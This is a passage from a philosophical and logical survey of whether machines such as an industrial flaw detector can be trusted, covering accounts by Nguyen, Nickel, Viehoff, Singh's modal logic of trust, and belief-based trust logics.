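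Thompson and Kirton's *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust* drops reliance from the analysis of trust but keeps the belief that the trustee would honour a commitment. The detector has no commitments to honour, so even if their account is right, it is still not something one can properly trust. The argument against trusting machines depends on the claim that trust includes an attitude beyond reliance that is suited only to beings with motives or commitments. Whether trust also includes reliance does not affect the argument.

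### Trust as not questioning

Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that one distinctive form of trust consists in no longer asking whether something will do its job. Objects can be trusted in this way, although most accounts assume that only agents can be trusted. A climber who trusts a rope puts its reliability out of mind, and someone who trusts an online calendar simply goes to the events it lists. As Viehoff describes the view, such a person relies on a thing and is disposed both to accept immediately that it will perform and to deflect questions about whether to accept this. An inspector who trusts her detector in this way passes each part it doesn't flag without a thought, and lets go of any doubt that occurs to her.

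Trust of this kind is still reliance plus a further attitude, but people can take that attitude toward a rope, or even the ground under their feet. Nguyen thinks it lets us bring other people and things into our agency. People couldn't get much done if they had to check every tool at every step.

Nguyen's view classifies some human cases differently from Baier's. On his view, if the people of Königsberg stopped wondering whether Kant would turn up, they trusted him, whatever they thought of his motives. The view has trouble with people who seem to trust while they check, such as a parent who trusts a babysitter but still telephones at nine o'clock. Viehoff reports that Emma Gordon has described cases of trust combined with monitoring. These cases do not refute Nguyen, since he claims to describe only one form of trust, but they suggest that there is more to trust than not questioning, and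 that people can sometimes trust while still questioning.

Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò defend a related notion, simple trust, which means relying on a system without checking on it or seeking more information about it. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a review of the philosophical debate, Durán and Pozzi (2025) ask why this should count as more than reliance, since people rely on many things without constantly updating their beliefs about them. Nguyen, at least, can reply that an inspector who would reconsider if a colleague raised a doubt differs in practice from one who would brush the doubt aside, and that it is useful to have a word for this difference.

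Whether "trust" is the best word depends partly on whether broken trust has to involve betrayal. Viehoff defends Nguyen by noting that failures of trust between people are often too minor for betrayal. A student who misses an online appointment causes only annoyance, while a violinist whose bow fails in the middle of a concert feels something stronger than disappointment. Viehoff suggests that all broken trust involves surprise, the sudden reversal of an expectation, which people can also feel about objects. But surprise seems too weak to take the place of betrayal. It doesn't give anyone a reason to demand an apology, and people also feel it when they confidently predict the weather and get wet.

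Human-factors researchers often warn against not questioning a machine as a form of misuse, since an inspector with the attitude Nguyen describes is unlikely to notice when the detector begins to drift. Her trust may still be well placed if the detector is good enough and someone else services it. Nguyen explains what the inspector's trust consists in and why she needs it, but not when she may stop questioning the detector.

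### Agency, functions and makers

Others accept that trust requires something like motives or obligations and look for a way machines could meet that requirement. Durán and Pozzi report that Georg Starke and colleagues credit AI systems with a minimal form of agency. Starke and colleagues compare these systems to the Berlin key, which its user cannot take out of the lock without locking the door. They argue that the key acts in a weak sense because its design helps to enforce a rule. But if a key has this kind of agency, such agency is not enough to make something answerable for what it does. Durán and Pozzi observe that the hard questions about responsibility remain.

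Philip Nickel's proposal is more promising because it separates what we expect of a machine from whom we hold responsible. On his account, to trust something is to give it discretion over something we value, and to expect that it will perform its function and that it ought to. Suppose a hospital doctor lets an AI system estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery. She expects the system to work as it should. If it does not, she can blame its developers, because they are obliged to make it work.

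Here "ought" can have much the same sense as in Andrew Jones's example of meat that ought to be ready after ninety minutes. A detector that misses an obvious crack has not worked as it should, though it has done nothing morally wrong. Durán and Pozzi object that this leaves it unclear whether a doctor trusts the system or its developers. Margit Sutrop holds that talk of trust in AI is really about the people and institutions responsible for it. Ryan similarly says that eBay users rely on the website and trust the company.

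This division is useful in practice because it keeps responsibility with people who can do something about a failure, but it describes users' thinking less well. The inspector may know nothing about the detector's makers, or may know they are careless and still think highly of this machine after using it for ten years. Durán and Pozzi add that developers cannot always foresee what a system that learns will do. That need not excuse the developers, but it means that confidence in them can differ from confidence in the system.

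### Instrumental dependence

Biccheri and colleagues think the debate overlooks the most noticeable feature of trust, which is that people use it to reach goals. They start with a relation they call *instrumental dependence* (ID), which has four places and can hold between a person and another person or between a person and a machine. Their formula for it uses categories from DOLCE, a formal classification of the basic kinds of things there are. If ID(*x*, *y*, *z*, *w*) holds, meaning that *x* instrumentally depends on *y* through *z* for *w*, then:

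- *x* is an agentive physical object (APO), which here means an agent with mental states, such as the inspector;
- *y* is a physical object (POB), either another agent or a technical artefact such as the detector;
- *z* is a perdurant (PD), something that happens over time, such as a scan;
- *w* is a goal, such as having the parts correctly sorted;
- at some time *t*, *z* satisfies *w* and *y* participates in *z*, or in symbols ∃*t* (sat(*z*, *w*, *t*) ∧ PC(*y*, *z*, *t*)).

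Biccheri and colleagues offer these conditions as necessary but not sufficient, and say they have yet to work out how the time of the goal relates to the time of the event that satisfies it. Read literally, the formula requires that the scan does satisfy the goal at some time. This implies that if the detector misses a crack and the batch goes out wrongly sorted, the inspector did not depend on the detector for that batch. Yet her dependence does harm precisely when the detector fails. The formula would fit better if it required only that the scan *would* satisfy the goal if it went as planned.

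Their explanation in words is also stronger than the formula. In the explanation, the goal can be satisfied *only* through an event in which *y* takes part, which is close to strong dependence, but the formula does not rule out the inspector doing the job by eye. Elsewhere they allow that the truster may be unable to reach the goal alone or may simply not want to, which would include weak dependence too. The formula also does not specify whose goal *w* is. They fill this gap in their conclusion with a sufficient condition, that *x* instrumentally depends on *y* if *x* counts on *y* to do *z* and so achieve *x*'s own goal *w*. The visitor to the plant does not meet this condition, because the visitor does not count on the detector for anything.

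Instrumental dependence is not enough for trust, since people can need each other's actions and cooperate without trusting each other. Biccheri and colleagues hold that trust also involves vulnerability. When the inspector leaves the sorting to the detector, she gives up reaching the goal by her own efforts, and the more she values the goal, the more a failure will hurt her. They assume that trust follows an act of delegation. Because delegation can be weak, requiring no agreement from the trustee, a machine can be a trustee.

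Biccheri and colleagues then argue that trustworthiness and dependability are the same property. Both are relative to a task and a context, come in degrees and can change over time. Both also go beyond reliability. Philosophers commonly say that trust is more than reliance, and engineers treat reliability as only one part of dependability. In the paper's account, reliability covers the risks that engineers can estimate statistically. It does not cover deliberate attacks in the same way, or circumstances nobody foresaw. A detector whose settings any visitor could alter over the factory's wireless network might have an excellent record and still not be dependable.

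The separation from reliability is convincing, but the equation is less so, because the two properties go beyond reliability in different ways. Dependability adds safety, security and ease of repair, whereas Baier adds goodwill. Biccheri and colleagues accept that we evaluate different qualities in people and in artefacts and form very different emotional bonds with them. They claim only that the means-end reasoning is the same. Ryan could accept that claim and call the shared attitude reliance. Biccheri and colleagues do show that this attitude has more content than a prediction, because it includes a goal, a plan and something to lose.

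They also disagree with Nguyen about the climbing rope. They say that a climber who has stopped thinking about the rope has *confidence* in it rather than trust, because her attitude no longer involves explicit reasoning about means and ends. People can have the same attitude towards their own memory or hands. Suppose an inspector weighs up a new detector and decides to use it. A year later, she passes parts without a thought when the detector stays silent. Biccheri and colleagues would say that she trusted the detector at first and that her trust has given way to confidence, while Nguyen would say that she has only now begun to trust it.

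### Choosing the concept by its purpose

When people agree on what the inspector does and believes but not on whether to call it trust, more examples may not settle the question. Viehoff proposes treating the question as one of conceptual engineering, which asks what concept it would be best for us to have. A good concept of trust should distinguish trust from mere reliance, help explain why people act and cooperate as they do, make sense of how they feel when trust fails, and account for distrust.

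Viehoff finds neither concepts that restrict trust to agents nor concepts that do not clearly better. Understanding trust as an expectation of goodwill explains how it can motivate people to cooperate, since they respond to being counted on. Understanding it as an unquestioning attitude explains how people extend their abilities with tools. Either concept can be used without problems as long as everyone knows which one they are using.

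People may apply the word "trust" to AI in the broad sense without realizing that they still have expectations that belong to the narrow one. Ryan fears that such people will overestimate what AI can do and that companies will escape responsibility for it. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has likewise warned that companies could blame a system's "autonomy" for their own failures. Viehoff replies that the confusion may be less common than these critics suppose. He cites research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman in which people willing to judge AI agents as trustworthy were no more likely to hold them fully responsible. Even where people are confused, one could correct how they explain the word instead of how they use it.

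Viehoff's most original argument concerns distrust. If machines are not the sort of thing one can trust, one cannot distrust them either, and can only rely on them or not. But people often have to use technology from large companies whose aims differ from theirs, and Viehoff thinks it valuable that they can feel and express distrust when they do, which may also push designers to do better. He therefore leans towards moderate accounts like Nickel's, which apply the concept of trust to machines but keep the idea that they *ought* to perform.

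This is a reason to want a word for relying warily, as the inspector does when she uses a poor detector because she has no time to do without it. It is a weaker reason to apply the word "distrust" to machines, because she can call the detector unreliable or unsafe and say that she distrusts the company that sold it. The company can answer that second complaint. How much the vocabulary affects what users and companies do is largely an empirical question, as Viehoff acknowledges.

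### Betrayal, malfunction and evidence

Suppose the detector misses a crack in a brake part, and the part fails on the road. If the detector was only something to rely on, this was a malfunction, and the inspector should ask about its sensor, its settings and whether she used it on an alloy it could not handle. Calling the failure a betrayal would send her looking for motives the detector does not have. But the maker may have known that the detector misses such cracks and still sold it for brake parts. The inspector would then have good reason to feel betrayed by the maker, even though the detector may have worked exactly as its designers expected. Denying that machines can be trusted therefore does not rule out betrayal when one fails, but it does mean looking for the betrayal in the people responsible for the machine.

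Whether we trust a machine or only rely on it also seems to affect what evidence we need. Ryan cites Onora O'Neill's view that competent people with the same evidence should come to agree about how reliable someone is, but need not agree about whether to trust them. We may trust someone with a mediocre record, as the parties to a peace treaty sometimes must. If trusting a machine were like this, its record of success could never settle whether to trust it.

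Durán and Pozzi give an example in which a good record is clearly not enough. Researchers reported in 2016 that a neural network could identify criminals from their facial features with about 95 per cent accuracy. Durán and Pozzi say that one could call the network reliable but could not trust its outputs, and that a judge who sentenced people by the shape of their noses would violate their rights. The judge would be wrong because the network's output is not a fair reason to punish someone, and it would not be one even at 99 per cent accuracy. The network's lack of good intentions has little to do with it, since a kindly human expert who judged guilt by people's noses would be no more acceptable.

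Even where motives matter, they matter in large part because they help predict future behaviour. Potter's sexist employer has treated the women who work for him well, but because they know his motive, they also know that this will not last if the law changes. A fair employer would go on treating them well. An employer's motive is evidence of how reliable he would be under other conditions, and a purely rational account of trust can use it. But such an account leaves out that the women may also want their employer to respect them, whether or not his respect changes how he acts.

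To decide whether to rely on a flaw detector, an inspector doesn't need its respect, but she does need evidence about how often it succeeds, under what conditions, and what happens when it fails. Its record is only part of this evidence, and Lee and See's other two grounds, process and purpose, matter too. If the only record she has comes from the maker's own tests, she must also judge whether the maker ran and reported them honestly, so the maker's motives are also relevant.

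## Trust as conditional dependence between two agents: Singh's logic

In *Trust as Dependence*, the computer scientist Munindar Singh (2011) defines trust as a relation between two agents, in which *x* trusts *y* to bring about a result *u* if a condition *r* holds. For example, the inspector trusts the detector to classify a casting correctly if she loads it. The definition doesn't mention beliefs and goals, which Castelfranchi and Falcone use to explain how the inspector can trust her detector, or motives, which Ryan says the detector would need for her to trust it.

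Singh borrows the idea from software architecture, which describes a system by its components and the connectors between them. Traditionally, one component relies on assumptions about what another will supply. When the components are agents, Singh proposes treating each connector as one agent's trust in another. An engineer can draw such a connector without knowing whether the agents have plans or beliefs, and Singh thinks that attributing a plan to a truster often requires assuming a great deal about it. In ordinary software, the trust exists only in the minds of the designers, who build it into the components. So a connector can run from the gate that diverts rejected castings to the detector that controls it, although neither has a mind.

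On this view, trust is normally conditional, and blind trust is the limiting case in which the condition is always true. Trust is stronger when its condition is easier to meet or its result is more demanding. An inspector who trusts the detector with any casting trusts it more than one who trusts it only with clean castings.

### Moments, periods and lists

Singh's relation is a *modal operator*. Whether "the inspector knows that the casting is sound" is true depends on more than whether the casting is sound, whereas "the casting is clean and the detector is on" is true exactly when both its parts are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* suggests that a mark of modal expressions is that one may have to look beyond the actual facts to tell whether they are true. Logicians usually do so by considering other possible worlds, which may be whole worlds, stages of a process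 or states of someone's information.

Singh starts with moments, each a snapshot of the world. A path is a run of successive moments, such as the casting on the bench, the casting in the scanner and the alarm sounding. A period is a stretch of a path from one moment to another. From each moment, he marks one path as real. This lets him state that the detector will classify the casting on whichever path turns out to be real, without claiming to predict the future.

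A condition corresponds to the set of moments at which it is true. A result corresponds to the set of all periods that end with it true, which are all the ways it could come about. Finally, a *standard* gives, for each moment, each ordered pair of agents and each condition, a list of the results for which the first agent trusts the second. Write T(*r*, *u*) for "the inspector trusts the detector to bring about *u* if *r*", [*r*] for the set of moments at which *r* is true, ⟨*u*⟩ for the set of periods that end with *u*, and S for the standard. Then:

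T(*r*, *u*) is true at moment *t* if and only if ⟨*u*⟩ ∈ S(*t*, [*r*])

Each result is a set of periods, so the list is a set of sets of periods. The usual alternative looks simpler. It uses an *accessibility relation*, which picks out certain worlds relative to the present one, and an operator like "necessarily" applies to whatever is true in all of those worlds. But Pacuit (2007) shows in *Neighborhood Semantics for Modal Logic* that anyone who uses such a relation must also accept several principles. If trust worked this way, the inspector would trust the detector for every logical truth, including that casting 12 is either flawed or not flawed. And if she trusted it for two results separately, she would automatically trust it for both together.

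Neither principle holds automatically with lists, an approach that comes from Richard Montague and Dana Scott. A logician who wants either principle adds a requirement on the lists. Singh (2008) had already worked out such requirements for commitments in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, using almost the same models. For example, to make two results combine, he requires that whenever both are on the list, the result that both hold is on it too. He could therefore adopt or drop each principle without changing the rest of the logic.

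### The rules in the factory

Most of the rules, or postulates, in Singh's logic concern active trust, where the result is still to come. *Completion*, *u* → ¬T(*r*, *u*), ends trust when the result arrives. Once the detector has classified casting 12 correctly, the inspector no longer trusts it to classify casting 12. This differs from ordinary usage, in which a success tends to raise our trust in a machine, because T applies to one result at a time. The inspector's trust in the detector for casting 13 is a separate matter. To express that the detector either has classified casting 12 correctly or is trusted to do so, she can use *u* ∨ T(*r*, *u*).

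*Activation*, T(*r* ∧ *s*, *u*) ∧ *r* → T(*s*, *u*), removes conditions as they come true. Suppose the inspector trusts the detector to classify a casting if she loads the casting and presses start. Once she has loaded it, her trust depends only on pressing start. Once she has pressed start, her trust is unconditional, which is written T(true, *u*). Singh calls a failure at that point "tantamount to a betrayal of trust", but he means only that she has met the conditions and the detector has not classified the casting, which requires no bad motive.

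*Partition*, T(*r*, *u* ∧ *v*) ∧ ¬*u* → T(*r*, *u*), splits a joint result. If she trusts the detector to classify the casting and save the scan, she trusts it to classify the casting, unless it has already done so. Without this exception, the rule would contradict completion. Another rule, T(*r*, *u*) ∧ T(*r*, *v*) → T(*r*, *u* ∧ *v*), combines two results that have the same condition. For this rule, Singh assumes that results are *stable*, meaning that once true they stay true. A detector with only one sensor cannot be scanning the left and right faces of a casting at the same moment, but it can *have scanned* both.

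Two further rules limit which conditions and results trust can connect. Under *avoid conflict*, T(*r*, *u*) → ¬T(*r*, ¬*u*), the inspector cannot trust the detector both to bring about a result and to prevent it on the same condition. Under *non-vacuity*, she cannot trust it for something that follows logically from the condition. For example, if she loads and weighs a casting, she has loaded it without any contribution from the detector.

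Non-vacuity is the closest of these rules to dependence in Castelfranchi and Falcone's sense, though not very close. It excludes a result that the condition logically guarantees, but not one that would have come about without the detector. If a colleague examines every casting and catches every crack, the inspector can still trust the detector to get the cracked castings rejected, though she hardly depends on it. The operator T doesn't mention a goal either, so the visitor who wants nothing from the detector can trust it. The inspector who is sure that it will jam on Monday morning can even trust it to jam, because no postulate excludes T(Monday, jam). Singh formalises a conditional expectation that one agent has of another, which amounts to dependence only if designers draw connectors where one part of a system really does need another.

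### Teams and second-hand trust

In Singh's logic, a team can be a truster or a trustee. If the inspector trusts the detector for a result, she also trusts the team of the detector and the gate for it. He compares this to trusting the post office because you trust your postman. This inference holds only if the team doesn't interfere with its member. He notes that you may trust a friend to take your side in a dispute, but not in one with the friend's employer. Similarly, the rule would fail if the gate sometimes overrode the detector.

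The *parallel teamwork* rule combines trust in different trustees. If the inspector trusts a washer to clean a casting when she loads it, and trusts the detector to classify a casting once it is clean, she trusts the two machines together to clean and classify a casting she loads. The *inference chain* rule does the same for several steps by a single trustee.

Singh's *mutual progress* rule is harder to accept. It says that if *x* trusts *y* to do *u* once *r* is done, and *y* trusts *x* to do *r* once *u* is done, then *x* trusts the pair of them to get both done. He has in mind successful business dealings, in which each side concedes something to the other. But the conclusion follows only if one of them will go first, which neither premise guarantees. If a conveyor delivers a casting whenever the detector signals that it is ready, and the detector gives that signal whenever the conveyor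 delivers a casting, both can do this perfectly and still wait forever.

Under *propagation*, trust passes from one agent to the next. Suppose the plant manager trusts the inspector to get the castings sorted when they arrive, and the inspector trusts the detector to sort them and measure the depth of any cracks. Then the manager trusts the inspector and detector, as a team, to sort the castings and measure the cracks. This describes fairly well who depends on whom in the plant, but it would be wrong as a statement about the manager's state of mind, since the manager may never have heard of the detector or asked for measurements. The manager is also exposed to any mistake the inspector has made about the detector.

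Another way to pass trust along is to nest it, so that the manager trusts the inspector to trust the detector. Drawel, Bentahar and colleagues found in *Formalizing Group and Propagated Trust in Multi-Agent Systems* that Singh's completion rule causes a problem for nested trust. In an earlier logic that followed this rule, anyone who trusts an agent for a result also trusts that agent to make it true that they do *not* trust it for that result.

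The same conclusion follows in Singh's logic from completion and partition. By completion, whenever the detector has classified casting 12, the inspector no longer trusts it to do so. "The detector has classified it" is therefore equivalent to "the detector has classified it and she no longer trusts it to". If she trusts the detector to bring about both parts of the second statement, then by partition she trusts it to bring about the end of her own trust. This is harmless if her trust ends because the job is done. It sounds absurd because "no longer trusts" also describes an inspector who has given up on the machine, and the logic's trust operator does not distinguish the two cases. Drawel and colleagues avoid the problem by dropping completion and returning to an accessibility relation. Their logic then implies trust in logical truths, which they think matters little in practice.

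### Well-placed and misplaced trust

None of these rules requires the detector to succeed. Singh treats success separately, and regards only the rules about the integrity and structure of connectors as broadly applicable, with some of the others suited to particular settings. Trust is *well placed* if its result comes true on the real path. As a postulate for trust whose condition has been met, this is:

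T(true, *u*) → RF*u*

R means "on the real path" and F means "now or later". Singh writes R*u*, without the F. By his own definitions, that would normally mean *u* is already true, in which case completion would have ended the trust. But his explanation in words makes clear that the result may come later.

Trust is *misplaced* if the result never comes: T(*r*, *u*) ∧ R¬F*u*, with the same correction. Singh proposes this as a description that designers can use to diagnose problems, not as a postulate. He also describes an *unexercised* connector, whose condition never comes true, as when someone trusts a banker to lend them money if they apply, but never applies.

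The formula for misplaced trust covers two different cases. In one, the inspector loads casting 12 and the detector misses a crack. In the other, she never loads casting 12, so the detector never classifies it. Singh's explanation fits only the missed crack, because he describes a trustee that fails once the connector is active. But if a designer adopts the postulate that all such trust is well placed, the missed crack becomes impossible. As long as the inspector still trusts the detector when she meets its conditions, activation makes her trust unconditional, and the postulate then requires the detector to succeed. The only misplaced trust left is trust in a detector that she never uses and that therefore has not failed.

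The postulate is sensible as a design requirement, since an engineer can check whether a proposed line would meet it. But it would be a mistake to describe a working factory this way, because by that standard a missed crack would prove that the inspector had never trusted the detector. Biccheri and colleagues' formula for instrumental dependence has a similar defect.

Time also causes difficulties for *persistence*, T(*r*, *u*) → T(*r*, *u*) U (*u* ∨ *r*), where U means "until". It is reasonable to keep trusting the detector when it hasn't classified a casting that the inspector hasn't loaded. But Singh's "until" requires *u* or *r* to happen eventually. Anyone who trusts a banker to lend them money if they apply must then eventually apply or get the loan without applying, which rules out Singh's own example. A weaker "until" that lets trust continue indefinitely if neither event happens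 would solve this.

Singh calls his rules for changing trust largely heuristic. In *skepticism*, the truster withdraws trust after a failure, and in *faith*, the truster extends it after a success. In the formula for skepticism, a failure means that the condition has come true but the result has not. This is also the case while a detector is still scanning, so the inspector needs a deadline to tell a slow detector from one that has failed.

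### Commitments, and machines that make none

Singh calls commitments and trust correlates. A commitment has the same form as trust but runs in the opposite direction, with *y* committing to *x* to bring about *u* if *r*. In *transient alignment*, whenever *x* trusts *y* for something, *y* has a matching commitment to *x*. *Whole-hearted alignment* also requires *y* to keep the commitment in force until it succeeds, so that success is not accidental. Under the converse rule, *exposure*, whoever receives a commitment trusts the other party to honour it. People do receive promises they don't trust, but Singh intends exposure as a rule of economy in design, under which a system should include a commitment only if some trust relies on it.

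His main example is a car insurance claim. A driver, John Doe, has an accident and reports it to Europ Assist, which runs a call centre for the insurer AGFIL and sends him to a garage. Lee Consulting Services obtains estimates and decides whether to honour the claim. Normally, the mechanic then repairs the car and AGFIL pays the mechanic. Doe activates his trust in the mechanic by bringing in the car, and the mechanic completes it by repairing the car. Doe may trust the mechanic to do the repair whether he brings the car in or has it towed. He may also trust AGFIL, Lee and the mechanic as a team to deal with his claim.

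Earlier models of this case listed the steps each party takes, or the commitments between them. Singh argues that knowing the commitments is not enough to predict how things will turn out. AGFIL has approved many mechanics in advance, and Doe will pick one he considers trustworthy. If AGFIL commits to put things right after a bad repair, Doe has more reason to trust an approved mechanic, or less need to, because he has less to lose. Singh therefore advises designers to work out which parties must trust which others before arranging commitments to support that trust.

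The flaw detector can't take part in this arrangement as an equal, because it makes no commitments. If a designer imposes transient alignment on every pair of agents, then the inspector does not trust the detector for anything. Hawley's account of trust also implies this, but here it follows from a rule that the designer could leave out. *Model checking combined trust and commitments in Multi-Agent Systems*, a later study, presents a logic that contains both notions and a way to check designs against it automatically, but whoever builds the model must still decide what counts as a commitment by a machine.

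One can look for the commitment elsewhere, usually with the maker, but a maker seldom commits to exactly what the inspector trusts the detector to do, which is to find the cracks in casting 12. The maker's commitment is more likely to resemble one in Singh's earlier paper, in which a vendor promises a refund if it fails. The maker can keep such a commitment even if the detector misses every crack.

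The team rule may offer a better solution. If the inspector trusts the detector, she trusts the team of detector and maker, and a team can be party to a commitment. A designer could require alignment only for teams that include someone able to commit. The designer would then have to ask which person or company answers for each result the inspector trusts the detector to deliver. If the maker promises only refunds, the design fails this test, and the plant knows it must bear the risk of missed cracks itself.

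### Trust in each result but not in all of them

The rule for combining results fails if trust requires a minimum probability of success. Suppose the inspector trusts the detector for a result when that result has a probability of at least 0.9. The detector has a 0.93 probability of classifying a casting correctly and a 0.93 probability of saving the scan. If these are independent, the probability that it does both is 0.93 × 0.93, or about 0.86, so she trusts it for each result but not for both together. Pacuit makes the same argument with a threshold of 2/3 and two events that each have a probability of 3/4, which gives 9/16 for both.

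The joint figure depends on how far the failures coincide, as with Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula, and here it can be anywhere from 0.86 to 0.93, so independence is not the cause of the trouble. She cannot tell from her two items of trust alone whether they combine.

The rule becomes absurd when it combines many results. Suppose the detector classifies 99 per cent of castings correctly, with independent errors, and the inspector trusts it with each of a thousand castings. Under the rule, she must also trust it to classify all thousand correctly, although the chance of this is about one in 23,000. Makinson (2012), in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, discusses a similar puzzle that he first raised in 1965. An author believes every statement in a book but admits in the preface that some of them must be wrong. He concludes that it can be rational to hold such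 beliefs even though they cannot all be true, and that the step from believing each statement to believing all of them together needs limits.

Singh could reject the rule by dropping his models' requirement that lists contain the combination of any two results on them. He could not have done this with an accessibility relation. He keeps the requirement, probably because it suits commitments so well. A merchant who has promised to send the goods and has also promised to send a warranty has promised to send both, however unlikely it is that both will arrive. The rule carries over to trust if trust is a view of what the other party *owes* us, but not if it is a view of what the other party *will do*. Only the second reading seems to be available for a flaw detector, since it owes the inspector nothing.

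Reliability can fall sharply along a chain of machines. If the washer, the detector and the gate each work with probability 0.93, given that the earlier machines have worked, the whole line works with probability 0.80. With ten such machines, the probability is 0.48. By parallel teamwork, an inspector who trusts each of the ten machines must also trust the whole line, even though it fails more often than not.

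Makinson does not recommend giving up combination altogether. He calls it a "lossy" rule, by analogy with the compression of digital images, and shows that the loss is limited. The probability that something goes wrong is at most the sum of the separate probabilities of failure, whether or not the failures are independent. If the inspector wants a line of ten machines to work with a probability of 0.9, she can divide the permitted 0.1 probability of failure equally among them and require 0.99 from each.

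The limit applies to a chain only if each machine's figure is for the castings that reach it in that chain. Suppose that of a thousand washed castings, ten are of a new alloy. The detector gets all ten wrong and the other 990 right, so it classifies 99 per cent of washed castings correctly. The washer washes every new-alloy casting. The inspector trusts the washer to wash new-alloy castings and trusts the detector to classify washed castings. Under parallel teamwork, she should therefore trust the two machines to wash and classify new-alloy castings, but they will never classify one correctly. In 2008, Singh was not convinced that chaining was natural in general, even for commitments, though he thought it made sense in some settings.

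A simpler rule in his logic, called *tighten*, has the same effect in one step. It extends trust under a condition to any stricter condition, unless the stricter condition already guarantees the result. If you trust customers to pay a dollar for a coffee, Singh says, you can trust them to pay a dollar for a coffee and a cookie. But if the inspector trusts the detector to classify the castings she loads, the rule also commits her to trusting it when those castings are covered in sand. Makinson points out that adding a condition can reduce a probability from almost one to zero, so there is no limit to how much less reliable the detector could be on the sandy castings.

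Singh can reply that the condition was incomplete. He accepts that trust depends on context, and would add the unstated preconditions, so that the inspector trusts the detector if the casting is clean, the alloy is familiar and the power stays on. This is good practice, but she can safely tighten the condition only if she has listed everything that could spoil the scan, including things she hasn't thought of. A belief-based rival, *Support + Belief = Decision Trust* (2024), uses a conditional that may stop holding when new conditions are added.

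Singh also says that degrees of trust would be a valuable extension, and suggests giving weights or probabilities to the sets of periods in his models. His current logic can rank trustees only by what the truster expects of them. Under it, an inspector who trusts one detector to find cracks, and another to find cracks and voids, trusts the second more, even if the first is much better at finding cracks. Drawel, Bentahar and Qu (2020) observe in *Computationally Grounded Quantitative Trust with Time* that qualitative logics like this generally ignore degrees of trust, and they offer a logic that includes them.

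### Constraining trust without judging it

Singh expects readers to ask how the inspector should decide whether the detector deserves her trust. He thinks this question confuses representing trust and reasoning about it soundly with judging whether someone is trustworthy, which often requires rules of thumb from the field in question. He compares his postulates to the axioms of belief and the rules of Bayesian inference, which restrict which beliefs a person can hold together but do not by themselves determine what anyone should believe. For example, an axiom may forbid believing both that a casting is sound and that it is flawed, but the inspector cannot work out from that axiom alone which is true.

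This is a fair defence of having such a logic. A designer who lists the trust relations in a plant can use the logic to find a connector that requires contradictory things, or a result that no single machine delivers but two together might. But this defence does not justify every rule in the logic. In the threshold case, an inspector whose probabilities are fully consistent can break the rule for combining results, so the rule restricts her more than consistency requires.

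The comparison with Bayesian inference also makes the logic seem slightly more complete than it is. Bayes' theorem requires a starting probability, but it then determines how far each observation should change that probability. Singh's postulates for skepticism and faith leave room for such a method without supplying one. He leaves it to those applying the logic to decide, in each application, which failures should reduce trust, and trust in what.

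In Singh's logic, an inspector who has watched the detector classify 10,000 castings and one who has only read the brochure can have exactly the same trust in it, T(*r*, *u*), with the same consequences. Leaving aside the optional rules, an inspector who trusts no machine satisfies every postulate, and so can one who trusts a useless detector. Even well-placed trust may be unwarranted, because Singh allows the success to be incidental. If the detector's sensor has failed and it passes every casting, but today's batch happens to have no flaws, the inspector's trust will be well placed all day.

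## Logics that build trust from belief, probability and proof

Singh's logic restricts which trust relations can hold together, but it leaves out what the truster believes. Most other logics of trust start from the truster's beliefs, and some add goals, probabilities or evidence. Pearce and Uridia (2015), in *Trust, Belief and Honesty*, describe two ways of relating trust to belief. One defines trust in terms of simpler notions such as belief and choice, while the other keeps trust as a basic notion and connects it with belief through axioms.

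### Believing what a source reports

Churn-Jung Liau took the second approach in *Belief, information acquisition, and trust in multi-agent systems* (2003). Liau's logic, BIT, has operators for belief, information and trust, and Dastani, Herzig and colleagues (2005), in *Inferring Trust*, restate its axioms. Write B*p* for "the inspector believes that *p*", I*p* for "the detector has informed her that *p*", and T*p* for "she trusts the detector's judgement on the truth of *p*". The central axiom is then:

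BI*p* ∧ T*p* → B*p*

If the inspector believes that the detector has reported a flaw in casting 12, and she trusts it on this point, she also believes that the casting has a flaw. The axiom also implies that if she knows the detector has reported a flaw but doesn't believe there is one, she does not trust it on this point.

In BIT, trust in one claim does not automatically extend to other claims, because the logic represents trust with lists, much as Singh's does. For example, an inspector can trust the detector when it reports both a crack and a void, since two sensors then agree, but not when it reports only a crack.

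Dastani and colleagues point out that BIT covers what follows from trust but says little about where trust comes from. They therefore add topics and questions to the logic. An agent that trusts a source on one claim also trusts it on any other claim with the same topic. An agent can also test a source by asking it something the agent already knows. In their example, an investor who knows the euro-dollar exchange rate asks a web service for it. If the answer is right, he also trusts the service on interest rates.

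This is reasonable for a web service that is either up to date or not, but it works badly for a flaw detector. If the inspector scans one casting with a known crack and the alarm sounds, she may trust the detector on all castings, even though a detector that always reports a flaw would pass the same test. Under the topic rule, a single false alarm that she overrules would also end her trust on every casting, even if the detector is right 99 times in 100.

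One of the optional axioms in BIT is *symmetric trust*, T*p* → T¬*p*. Suppose the detector in the earlier example of 1,000 parts shows a green light instead of staying silent. Its silence was correct far more often than its alarms, so the inspector would have good reason to trust the green light but not the alarm, a combination that symmetric trust rules out.

Pearce and Uridia object instead that, in BIT, one can trust a source on *p*, and believe that it has reported *p*, without believing that the source itself believes *p*. They find this counterintuitive and propose an axiom under which the truster believes that the source believes *p*, or at least that it does not believe the opposite. The stronger version makes sense for a flea-market trader who assures a customer that a toaster works. But a flaw detector has no beliefs, so an inspector who understood this could never trust it under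 the stronger version. For machines, it is therefore an advantage that BIT does not require the truster to attribute beliefs to the source.

The logician Robert Demolombe breaks trust in a source down further, into six properties that the truster may believe the source has. Amgoud and Demolombe (2014), in *An argumentation-based approach for reasoning about trust in information sources*, define them as follows:

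| Trust in the source's | The truster believes that |
|---|---|
| sincerity | if the source reports *p*, it believes *p* |
| competence | if the source believes *p*, *p* is true |
| validity | if the source reports *p*, *p* is true |
| cooperativity | if the source believes *p*, it reports *p* |
| vigilance | if *p* is true, the source believes *p* |
| completeness | if *p* is true, the source reports *p* |

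Trust in sincerity and competence together implies trust in validity, but a person can trust validity without trusting either. For example, a patient may accept a diagnosis because she thinks the doctor is only passing it on from a sincere and competent assistant. Likewise, trust in vigilance and cooperativity together implies trust in completeness.

Only validity and completeness make no reference to the source's beliefs, so only they apply to a detector. Validity corresponds closely to compliance, and completeness to narrow reliance. If the detector raises an alarm, an inspector who trusts its validity concludes that the part has a flaw. If it stays silent, an inspector who trusts its completeness concludes that the part is sound, just as people in a building conclude that the lift is working because the guard has not warned them of a failure.

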